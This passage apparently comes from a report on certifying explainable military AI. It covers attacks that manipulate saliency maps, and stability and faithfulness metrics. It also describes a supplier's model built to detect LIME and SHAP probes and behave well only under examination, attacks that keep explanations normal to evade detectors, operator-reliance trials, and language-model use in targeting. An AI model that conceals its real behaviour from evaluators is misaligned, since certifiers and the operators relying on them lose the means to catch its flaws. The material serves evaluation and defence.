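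The work closest to certification is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which Gross and colleagues used their understanding of small networks that pick the largest number in a short list to prove minimum levels of accuracy. More faithful explanations of how a network worked led to tighter guarantees, so the tightness of a guarantee is a kind of faithfulness score. Gross and colleagues identify a key obstacle to such proofs, which is that small unexplained errors accumulate through the calculation. A classifier with hundreds of millions of parameters would have far more of these errors.

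For now, mechanistic interpretability is more useful to a certifying body for investigating a specific suspicion than for giving a model an overall score. If it reveals a unit that seems to respond to bare earth, testers can check this by swapping the ground in real images and counting how many of the model's labels change.

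## Manipulated explanations and how to measure resistance to them

Faithfulness tests usually assume that nobody is trying to mislead the evaluator. In military use an enemy or a supplier may be, and they can do it in three ways:

| What happens | Who could cause it | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| The input changes so that the explanation shifts while the output stays the same | an enemy who can alter what the model sees | an analyst dismisses a correct label |
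| The input changes so that the output is wrong while the explanation looks normal | the same enemy | an analyst accepts a wrong label |
| The model's design makes its explanations hide what it uses | a supplier, or someone who tampers with training | a certifying body approves a flawed model |

In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) call an attack that changes only the explanation "prediction-preserving" and one that keeps the explanation normal "explanation-preserving". Concealment by the builder is the most awkward problem for a certifying body, because the builder supplies the model and is also under assessment.

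### Shifting the explanation while the label stays

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to an image that alter its saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. The search resembles PGD, except that each step increases the difference between the old and new maps instead of the model's loss. They tested the attack on three explanation methods, using 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had labelled correctly. One version of the attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre.

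Both versions worked far better than random changes. But even moving each pixel by 8 brightness levels in a random direction left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. A targeted version moved the map's highlighting from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, while the network still labelled the truck correctly. An analyst who saw a highlighted cloud might well dismiss a correct warning about a military truck.

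An attacker can also choose the whole map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images to minimise

‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*\*‖² + γ‖*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)‖²,

where *x*′ is the altered image, *h* gives its explanation, *h*\* is the map the attacker wants, *g* gives the model's outputs and γ sets how strongly the search protects those outputs. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, and the target was always the map of another, randomly chosen image. The new maps closely resembled their targets, every label stayed the same, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. In one demonstration the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

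Because these attacks use the network's gradients, they suit an enemy who has recovered the model. But *eXIAA* (2025) describes a one-step attack that needs neither the model's weights nor its architecture, so keeping the model secret is not enough to protect its explanations.

### Why a tiny change can move a map so far

The toy network from the discussion of proofs shows the cause. Its score is

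*s* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 1.8.

At *x*₁ = 2.01 and *x*₂ = 2, the score is 2.20 and the gradient is (0, 2), so only the second pixel seems to matter. At *x*₁ = 1.99, the score is 2.19 and the gradient is (1, 1), so both pixels seem to matter equally. The explanation changes substantially even though the input has moved by only 0.02 and the score by 0.01.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the output of a ReLU network as piecewise linear and its gradient as piecewise constant, with jumps between pieces. A large network has an enormous number of pieces. An attacker looks for a nearby boundary where the gradient changes a lot but the output hardly changes.

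Dombrowski and colleagues therefore round off the sharp corner in each ReLU when they compute the explanation, without changing the model's outputs. This undid the manipulation in their tests. SmoothGrad's averaging had a similar effect but typically took 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. Even when the attacker knew about the smoothing and attacked it directly, both methods were much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed ones. However, an explanation computed with rounded-off ReLUs describes a slightly different network from the one that produced the label.

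Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, report that ordinary training can make explanations harder to manipulate with almost no extra computation. They also prove that this gain often doesn't extend to explanations based on attention, the mechanism by which transformers weigh different parts of an input. They restored the gain by replacing the usual form of attention, which changes the model's design. A certifying body therefore can't assume that a result for an older kind of network holds for a transformer.

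### A model that behaves well only under examination

LIME and SHAP probe a model with altered inputs, and a dishonest supplier can build a model that detects them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, consider someone who wants to field a biased model but must give customers and regulators access to its outputs. Their construction combines a biased model, a harmless one, and a detector that predicts whether an input is real or comes from an explanation method. Inputs it classifies as real go to the biased model, and the rest go to the harmless one.

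They tried this on three collections of records about people. The biased model decided purely by race or gender, and the harmless one used an unrelated feature. The attack succeeded when the explanation no longer ranked race or gender first:

| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement with the biased model on real cases, in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
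| Crime in communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the LIME attack, the combined model agreed with the biased one on every real case. SHAP was harder to mislead. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, the attack's success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities.

A supplier could do the same with the invented vehicle classifier. Suppose it labels any vehicle on bare earth as military. LIME's grey patches are probably easy to recognise. If the model switches to a better rule whenever it detects them, LIME will list the gun barrel and the tracks, and the model's reliance on bare earth will stay hidden. The experiments used tabular data, so success rates may differ for images.

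Evaluators should use several explanation methods and not announce them in advance, because models built to mislead LIME didn't mislead SHAP, and those built to mislead SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing LIME's settings made no difference. Evaluators can also make their altered images realistic, for example by replacing bare earth with grass, because the deception fails when the detector can't distinguish test images from real ones.

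Explanations can be manipulated even when evaluators have access to the model's weights. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a model's outputs on realistic data only partly determine its gradients. Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and whoever trains the model can freely choose how steeply the output changes as the input moves off that surface. A saliency map includes those slopes, so two models could agree on every real photograph and still produce very different maps.

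### Measuring how far an explanation moves

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation within a budget. Yeh and colleagues define it as

max-sensitivity = the maximum of ‖Φ(*x*′) − Φ(*x*)‖ over all *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *r*,

where Φ is the list of numbers in the explanation and *r* is the budget. For the toy network at *x*₁ = 2.01, with a budget of 0.02, the largest change is from (0, 2) to (1, 1), a distance of √2, or about 1.41.

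Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

local Lipschitz estimate = the maximum of ‖Φ(*x*′) − Φ(*x*)‖ ÷ ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ over nearby *x*′.

For the same two points, the ratio is 1.41 ÷ 0.02, or about 71. If the points were ten times closer together but still on either side of the jump, it would be about 707. The ratio has no upper limit for gradients of ReLU networks, which is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no single value is ideal and use the ratio only to compare methods. In their tests, LIME was especially unstable.

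Nobody can check every nearby input, so evaluators estimate both measures by sampling or searching. Yeh and colleagues sample at random. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limit their search to 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because those methods are slow. As with attacks on labels, a weak search makes explanations look more robust than they are.

Top-feature overlap, which shows how far two explanation methods agree, can also compare one method's maps before and after an attack. Suppose that evaluators divide an image of a military truck into 100 patches and list the ten most important. After an attack, the label is still "military" but only three of those ten remain in the top ten:

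overlap = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%.

Two unrelated rankings would share one patch on average, or 10%, so the attack has removed most of the agreement. If evaluators had listed 20 patches and 12 had remained, the overlap would be 60%, so a requirement has to specify the length of the list. The overlap also doesn't measure where the new patches are. Seven new patches elsewhere on the truck would matter much less than seven on a nearby hedge. Ghorbani and colleagues found that how far the map's centre moved matched people's impression of the change better than overlap did.

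To calculate an attack success rate, evaluators have to decide how much an explanation must change to count as a failure. They could count an attack as successful if the label stays the same and the top-ten overlap falls below 50%. If that happens for 760 of the 950 images that the classifier labels correctly, the success rate is 80%. If random changes of the same size have the same effect on 285 of these images, or 30%, then much of the instability doesn't depend on an attacker, and sensor noise could cause it.

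### Why a perfect stability score can be worthless

An explanation that never changes has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, even if it has nothing to do with the model. Stability scores therefore mean little without a measure of faithfulness.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) found in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* that two gradient methods, applied to the last layer of one network, produced almost the same grid-like pattern every time. These maps were among the most stable in the study, but they were no better than chance at picking out the right picture from a grid of four. They still did well on a deletion test, probably because removing pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the network whatever the picture shows. A certifying body that relied only on stability and that one faithfulness test would have approved them.

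Researchers disagree about whether making explanations more stable makes them less faithful. In Yeh and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, SmoothGrad improved plain gradients on both measures, cutting max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, ranked SmoothGrad second for stability and last for fidelity. The two groups define fidelity differently and used different networks, so a supplier could cite whichever result suited its product. Yeh and colleagues recommend only moderate smoothing, because too much would push every explanation towards the same useless constant.

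An explanation ought to change when the model's reasoning changes, which is a good argument against demanding stability at all. The toy network's gradient is correct on both sides of the jump. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that their saliency maps also measure the network's sensitivity correctly before and after the attack, and that the network itself is fragile. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the need for stability depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence, including noise, but someone trying to understand what the model has learned may need explanations that are steadier than the model itself.

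Kiourti and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of fragility by comparing explanations only for inputs that the model treats as similar. For each image, they train a small generator to produce variants with the same label and a similar score, then average the change in the explanation. They tested this measure on a well-trained and a badly trained model for each of three datasets. An older sensitivity measure ranked explanation methods differently for the two models, while theirs ranked them in the same order. Their measure is a fairer way to compare explanation methods, but because it is an average, it doesn't show how much an enemy could change an explanation in the worst case.

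To check whether the model or the explanation is at fault for a particular pair of images, evaluators can hide the ten highlighted patches in each. If the score falls sharply both times, the model has probably switched to different cues, which should worry a certifying body. If it falls sharply only for the original image, the attack has probably broken the explanation.

### What a proof about an explanation guarantees

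Some smoothed explanations come with a mathematical limit on how fast they can change. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the change in the explanation is at most

(*G* ÷ 2σ) × the change in the input,

where *G* is the size of the model's largest gradient and σ is the amount of noise. If *G* is 4 and σ is 0.5, an input change of 0.1 can move the explanation by at most 0.4. More noise gives a tighter limit and a blurrier explanation.

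Anani and colleagues prove guarantees for individual pixels. They make 100 noisy copies of an image, compute an explanation map for each, and mark the highest-scoring pixels, such as the top 30%, as important. If a pixel gets the same mark in a large enough share of copies, the theory behind randomised smoothing guarantees that it keeps that mark for every image within a certain radius. The formula for the radius is the same as for labels, with the required share in place of *p*. With σ = 0.15 and a required share of 0.75, the radius is 0.10. Pixels that don't reach the required share get no guarantee.

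That radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is an ℓ2 distance of about 26 brightness levels. In an image of 10,000 pixels, it covers a change of about a quarter of a level to every pixel, whereas the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues changed pixels by up to 8 levels. Across 12 explanation methods and five networks, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network one layer at a time, best combined stability, localisation and faithfulness. Dombrowski and colleagues had manipulated unsmoothed LRP, so the guarantee applies only to the smoothed version.

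The proof shows that the map is stable, but not that the label is, and it doesn't show that a highlighted pixel affects the model's output. A change to the input could turn "military" into "civilian" while the map stays provably stable, which is what an enemy would want from an explanation-preserving attack.

### Whether odd explanations reveal an attack

If an enemy makes a tank look civilian, the explanation map might highlight something strange, such as a painted panel, and alert the analyst. An analyst may catch careless attacks this way. But random noise also changes maps a lot, so a detector that flags unusual maps could produce many false alarms when a sensor is noisy.

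An enemy who knows about the detector can also force a wrong label while keeping the explanation close to the original. In Dombrowski and colleagues' formula, the attacker would set the target map to the original one and replace the second term with one that rewards a wrong label. Wang and Jia cite earlier studies that carried out such attacks. Adaptive attacks by Tramèr and colleagues have defeated other detectors. Testers should therefore search for attacks that produce a wrong label and avoid detection at the same time, and count only those as successful. A detection rate measured on attacks that ignored the explanation is likely to be far too high.

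Wang and Jia offer a partial solution for one kind of model. Suppose a model labels intelligence reports "urgent" or "routine" by classifying 1,000 copies of each report, each showing a random fifth of the words, and taking a majority vote. An urgent report gets 560 votes for "urgent" and 440 for "routine". To change the result to "routine" by altering one word, an enemy must switch at least 61 votes, all from the roughly 200 copies that show that word. If 88 of those copies already voted "routine", at least 149, or about 75%, must vote "routine" after the attack. Among the copies that show a typical other word, only about 50% do, so the altered word stands out.

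EnsembleSHAP scores each word by this share, and Wang and Jia prove a minimum number of altered words that must appear among the top-ranked ones after a successful attack. The guarantee holds even if the enemy knows the method, but it weakens as the enemy alters more words. In tests on film reviews with planted backdoor triggers, the five top-ranked words included 89% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. (The comparison is not quite like for like, because Wang and Jia calculated the Shapley values for the underlying model rather than the voting one.)

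Ranking the words in a report helps an analyst who already suspects an attack find the altered ones. The ranking doesn't detect an attack by itself, since every report has five top-ranked words whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

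## Measuring whether explanations help operators

An explanation can accurately describe a model's computation without helping the person reading it. Suppose a saliency map correctly shows that the hypothetical vehicle classifier relied on the shadow beside a truck. An analyst with eight seconds per image may miss the shadow, or may see it without knowing that shadows often mislead this model. This supports the American manual's focus on whether users can predict, interpret and react to a system's behaviour, because users who can do those things know when to overrule the model.

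Saliency maps have done poorly by this standard. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that LRP maps helped people learn about some of the features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. In a 50-person experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), participants used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

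Developers rarely test whether their explanations help people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, had validated their methods with human participants.

### What testers can measure

To measure how well operators can predict a model's output, testers show them an image and its explanation, hide the model's label and ask them to guess it. Operators have to score higher than someone who always expects the model to be right.

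Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that operators get right after seeing the model's output. Testers need three groups to interpret it: operators working alone, operators who see only the model's label, and operators who see the label and the explanation. Comparing the last two groups isolates the explanation's effect, since comparing the last group with the first would also include the label's effect.

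Operators can also state how sure they are. In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), participants used a simulated tracking display to predict where a vessel was heading and whether the coast guard might need to intercept it. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an 80% chance that a vehicle is military scores 0.04 if it is and 0.64 if it isn't.

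Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To measure it, testers record the operator's answer before and after revealing the model's. Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, use two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = times the operator switches to the model's answer ÷ cases where the operator was wrong at first and the model was right

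RSR = times the operator keeps the first answer ÷ cases where the operator was right at first and the model was wrong

Suppose an analyst is initially wrong and the classifier right on 20 images, and the analyst switches to the classifier's answer on 12 of them. The analyst's relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 60%. On another 10 images the analyst is initially right and the classifier wrong, and the analyst keeps the original answer on 7, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 70%. Testers have to report both because an analyst who always followed the classifier would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR.

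A low RSR is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's advice, and a low RAIR is a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Both can kill people, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the case of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

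Decision time is easy to log, and testers should report both the average time and how many decisions came too late. To measure workload, testers usually ask operators to rate their mental effort and time pressure after the task. They can also give operators a second task, such as answering radio calls, and count the calls they miss.

Questionnaires on satisfaction and trust are the easiest measure to use. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" from 1 to 5. Such ratings show whether people like an explanation, but not whether their trust is deserved.

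### When agreement rises and accuracy doesn't

In this invented trial, analysts label 100 difficult images with the classifier's help. The classifier is right on 80 of them.

| | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst agrees when the model is right (80 images) | 64 | 70 |
| Analyst agrees when the model is wrong (20 images) | 8 | 14 |
| Total agreement | 72 | 84 |
| Correct final decisions | 76 | 76 |
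| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Without explanations, the analysts accept 64 right labels and reject 12 wrong ones, so 76 decisions are correct. With explanations, they accept 70 right labels and reject only 6 wrong ones, so the total is still 76. A supplier could truthfully report that explanations raised trust and agreement. Accepting every label would have given 80 correct decisions in both cases.

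Whether this result is harmless depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that an enemy's attack cuts the classifier's correct labels from 80 to 40, and the analysts go on accepting right and wrong labels at the same rates as before. Those without explanations would make 68 correct decisions (32 right labels accepted and 36 wrong ones rejected). Those with explanations would make 53. An explanation that doesn't reduce correct decisions in an ordinary trial can therefore reduce them sharply under attack, and testers could predict this only if they reported agreement separately for right and wrong labels.

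*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes experiments in which explanations based on rules or examples led people to rely more on predictions, including incorrect ones, without making their final decisions more accurate.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, was the largest military effort to test explanations on people. Its intended users were people who depend on an AI system's output, such as intelligence analysts or operators of autonomous vehicles. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists what these users want to know, including when the system fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error.

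Eleven teams built models and explanations, another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. DARPA had planned for every team to work on one of two shared problems, in data analysis or autonomy, but decided it would learn more from a variety of tasks. The evaluators scored the design of each team's user study, including its task, participants, hypotheses and analysis. This probably improved the individual studies, but it left the programme without a ranking of explanation methods on a common task, which a certifying body would have found very useful.

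About 12,700 people took part in the studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, gives the main results:

- People preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only on tasks that were difficult enough for people to need them.
- They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable for unusual cases.
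- The effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.
- Measurements could change over time.

The last result matters for certification because an afternoon's trial may not show how an operator will treat the explanations after six months. Turek also reports that letting users give the system advice increased their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved.

In one medical study, radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain an algorithm were better at predicting its answer than at diagnosing a collapsed lung. The explanation succeeded by that measure, but a doctor who can predict the algorithm's answer still has to work out whether it is right.

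The psychology team was also meant to build a computational model of explanation, but this proved too ambitious. Testers therefore have no formula for predicting whether an explanation will work and still need to try it on people. Results from one task may not carry over to another. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in the programme, concluded that explanations need to be closely tailored to the scenario.

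### Experiments on targeting and drones

The largest recent military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of an AI tool for military targeting. Its two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, which explanations reduced, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. A co-author, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information closed the gap. The study found no automation bias.

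This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends. It is weaker evidence that explanations improve decisions, because willingness to approve a strike isn't a measure of accuracy. Treating the AI and the intelligence officers alike is an improvement only if they are about equally reliable. (Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study with clear limitations.)

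Kahn and colleagues measured correct and incorrect reliance but didn't test explanations. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds, then offered advice from an AI or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, though some who rejected it may simply have been sure of their first answer.

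Nguyen and colleagues tested explanations and reliance together in a study of 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning. Participants checked 20 alerts from a model that detects cyberattacks on drones. The model was right on 14 alerts and wrong on 6. One group saw only the model's verdict, another also had a dashboard of explanations including SHAP values, and the third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence.

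| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| RSR | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations raised joint accuracy, but the model was right on 70% of the alerts, so someone who accepted every verdict would have done almost as well as either group with explanations. Participants with the chatbot gave up a correct first answer nearly nine times in ten when the model disagreed, yet they rated their trust slightly higher than the dashboard users did (4.23 against 4.20).

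Research on uncrewed vehicles is more encouraging. In these experiments, "transparency" means showing an operator the automation's goals, its reasons and the expected outcome of its plan. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes studies in which transparency helped operators correctly accept and correctly reject the automation's proposals more often. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* adds that operators have gained this accuracy without taking longer to decide or perceiving a higher workload, but that information about the automation's confidence doesn't improve accuracy. However, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites some studies with no benefit and one in which transparency made people too ready to agree with the automation.

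A likely reason for the difference is that an operator can check a proposed route against the map but can't easily check a SHAP value against anything. Heatmaps may help for the same reason when they direct an expert to something visible. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues found in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) that heatmaps improved specialists' performance on inspection tasks.

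### Explanations of a model under attack

No public study appears to have given military operators explanations from a model under attack. Nguyen and colleagues' alerts were about attacks on drones, but nobody tampered with the model that raised them.

The closest evidence comes from Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. They used unaltered photographs that an image classifier gets confidently wrong and people find easy. They asked 160 people which of two labels the classifier had chosen, with or without saliency maps and example images. The coefficients they report imply these rates of correct prediction for a typical participant:

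| Photograph | No explanation | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 97% | 95% |
| Classifier wrong, ordinary photograph | 27% | 44% |
| Classifier wrong, natural adversarial image | 26% | 49% |

Without help, people mostly assumed that the classifier saw what they saw. The maps weakened that assumption, but participants still predicted the classifier's errors correctly no more than half the time, and they became slightly worse at predicting its correct labels. If these effects held for the vehicle classifier, maps would make analysts worse at predicting it overall at its 5% error rate. The maps would start to help once the error rate passed roughly 10% to 14%, as it might under attack.

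An enemy who chooses the image can also interfere with the map, so natural images are an easier test than real attacks. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) used deliberately altered photographs and reported that explanations always lessened the alterations' effect on people, but its participants only had to say whether a label suited a picture. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied written explanations and found that people who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as right answers with honest ones (4.53 against 4.59 out of 7).

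Explanations may be more useful to specialists who are looking for tampering. Turek describes a tool that helped people find "poisoned" classifiers, which have a hidden backdoor. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems alone. That supports using explanations before certification, but it doesn't show that an operator in the field would notice an attack.

A certifying body could run the missing trial itself. Some operators would see only labels, and others would also see explanations. Testers would attack some of the images to make the label wrong, and in a portion of these they would also keep the map looking normal. If RSR on the attacked images is lower for the operators with explanations, the explanations are making the attacks more effective.

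### Students, time limits and satisfied users

Many of these experiments use whoever is available. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 undergraduates chose vehicles for 150 missions. Even cadets may be unusual. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets also got 77% of practice images right, compared with 52% for the public, but the difference in automation bias between the two groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this.

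Students can still help screen out bad explanations at low cost, and not every finding depends on who takes part, as the similar rates of rejected advice show. But expertise can change how people use explanations. The National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate with more explainable advice, while self-described experts engaged with sophisticated algorithms only grudgingly. The final trial therefore needs operators from the units that will use the model. Researchers would like this too, but *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that a truly realistic task may be classified, which could rule out civilian participants or publication, though a defence ministry doesn't need to publish its trial.

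Time pressure is easier to reproduce in a trial than expertise. The cadets had only seconds, but they had no explanations to read. How people perform when auditing drone alerts after an incident is a poor guide to how a crew will perform when deciding whether to fire. Evaluators can address this by running trials at operational speed and including the operators' other duties. Designers can also show fewer explanations. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teams, reports that explanations work better when they appear in response to specific triggers, such as low confidence or a high-risk action, than when they appear constantly.

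The chatbot study shows how misleading a trust score from a questionnaire can be. But *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) offers some evidence in favor of questionnaires. It combined questions on transparency, usability and how easily people can simulate the system into one scale, and the scores correlated with performance as well as trust. Questionnaires can also show that operators find an explanation confusing or never look at it. They are a reasonable addition to a trial that measures decisions, but a certifying body shouldn't accept them as a substitute for one.

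A trial also needs many model errors. A classifier that is right 95% of the time makes only about five mistakes in 100 images, too few to measure RSR. If testers add more, operators may notice that the model is unreliable and become more careful than they would be in service. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A trial with many errors could therefore make operators look safer than they are. Testers could first give operators a long run of mostly correct labels, then insert the errors, and repeat this with many operators.

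### Whether operators need explanations at all

Britain's JSP 936 puts a system's tested performance ahead of explanations of its individual outputs. Many commanders would probably agree, since soldiers rely on plenty of equipment they can't explain. The cadets changed their answer more often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%).

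The cadets' trust in the "tested" label was misplaced. The experiment varied the accuracy of the advice independently of its description, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. In the field, a certificate could create the same misplaced trust if the tests didn't resemble the mission.

Demanding explanations could also mean giving up useful capabilities. JED (2025) describes an AI that made a decision no expert understood and that proved critical to victory. According to War on the Rocks, the more creative an AI is, the harder it is for people to comprehend. If so, requiring operators to understand every recommendation would exclude some of the best ones. CNAS says developers should stress explainability for operators early, because novel tactics can hinder a system's adoption if testers and operators can't make sense of them.

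The legal objection to relying on test results is harder to dismiss. The law of war prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and someone has to make that judgement for each attack. A commander who knows that a classifier is right 95% of the time still doesn't know whether it has misidentified a particular truck. If a strike kills civilians, investigators also need to establish who knew what and whether anyone should have noticed the error. In their introduction to an Australian Army collection on military AI, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask whether armed forces' decision-making systems and procedures can sustain lawful judgement and meaningful accountability.

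To justify a strike, a commander needs to know which sensor saw the target, how long ago, and whether another source agrees, but not how the network computed its label. An investigator needs the original image, the model version, its test results for those conditions and the name of whoever approved the strike. A saliency map adds to this only if it is faithful, and an unfaithful one would put a false reason on the record. For a label that starts a strike, it seems better to always require the evidence behind the target and a complete log, and to require explanations of the model only where a trial has shown that they help operators reject its mistakes.

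## Language models: attack rates and the reasons models give

Most of the metrics so far suit a model with one fixed task, such as labelling vehicles. Armed forces now also rely on large language models, which are networks trained to continue text that can summarise reports, write code, answer questions and interpret images. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial models. About half a million used generative AI almost every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure for total users. The portal offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and officials plan to put such models on secret and top-secret networks too.

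### Claude, Maven and the war with Iran

The best-known military use of language models is in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines drone and satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence for commanders. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders could then generate lists of targets by type, rank them by importance, and get new lists from damage reports within minutes. In Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of Maven users has doubled since January to over 100,000.

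Accounts of Claude's part in the campaign differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A source told CBS News (*How the military is using AI in war*) that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still directed the targeting. The Pentagon hasn't said exactly what the model did. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Palantir lists six capabilities for the system, including generative AI and computer-vision detections. Anyone testing Maven would therefore have to test an image detector, a language model and how each uses the other's output.

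On the first day of the campaign, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Central Command found in a preliminary assessment that intelligence maps didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. A language model that summarised those maps perfectly would have repeated their mistake, so testing the model alone couldn't have revealed it.

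The Pentagon has since moved Maven to other companies' models, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September that this had happened "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). These statements don't show how often the new models make mistakes, and any test results for Claude no longer apply.

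### Inputs with no natural budget

Text has no good equivalent of the perturbation budget ε. Testers can count the altered words, but the count doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to an order reverses its meaning, while a completely reworded paragraph may still mean the same thing. Testers also often lack a single correct output to compare against, since two good summaries of a report may share few sentences.

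The attacks differ too. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer or operator has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is probably the bigger worry for intelligence work, because an enemy writes some of what the model reads.

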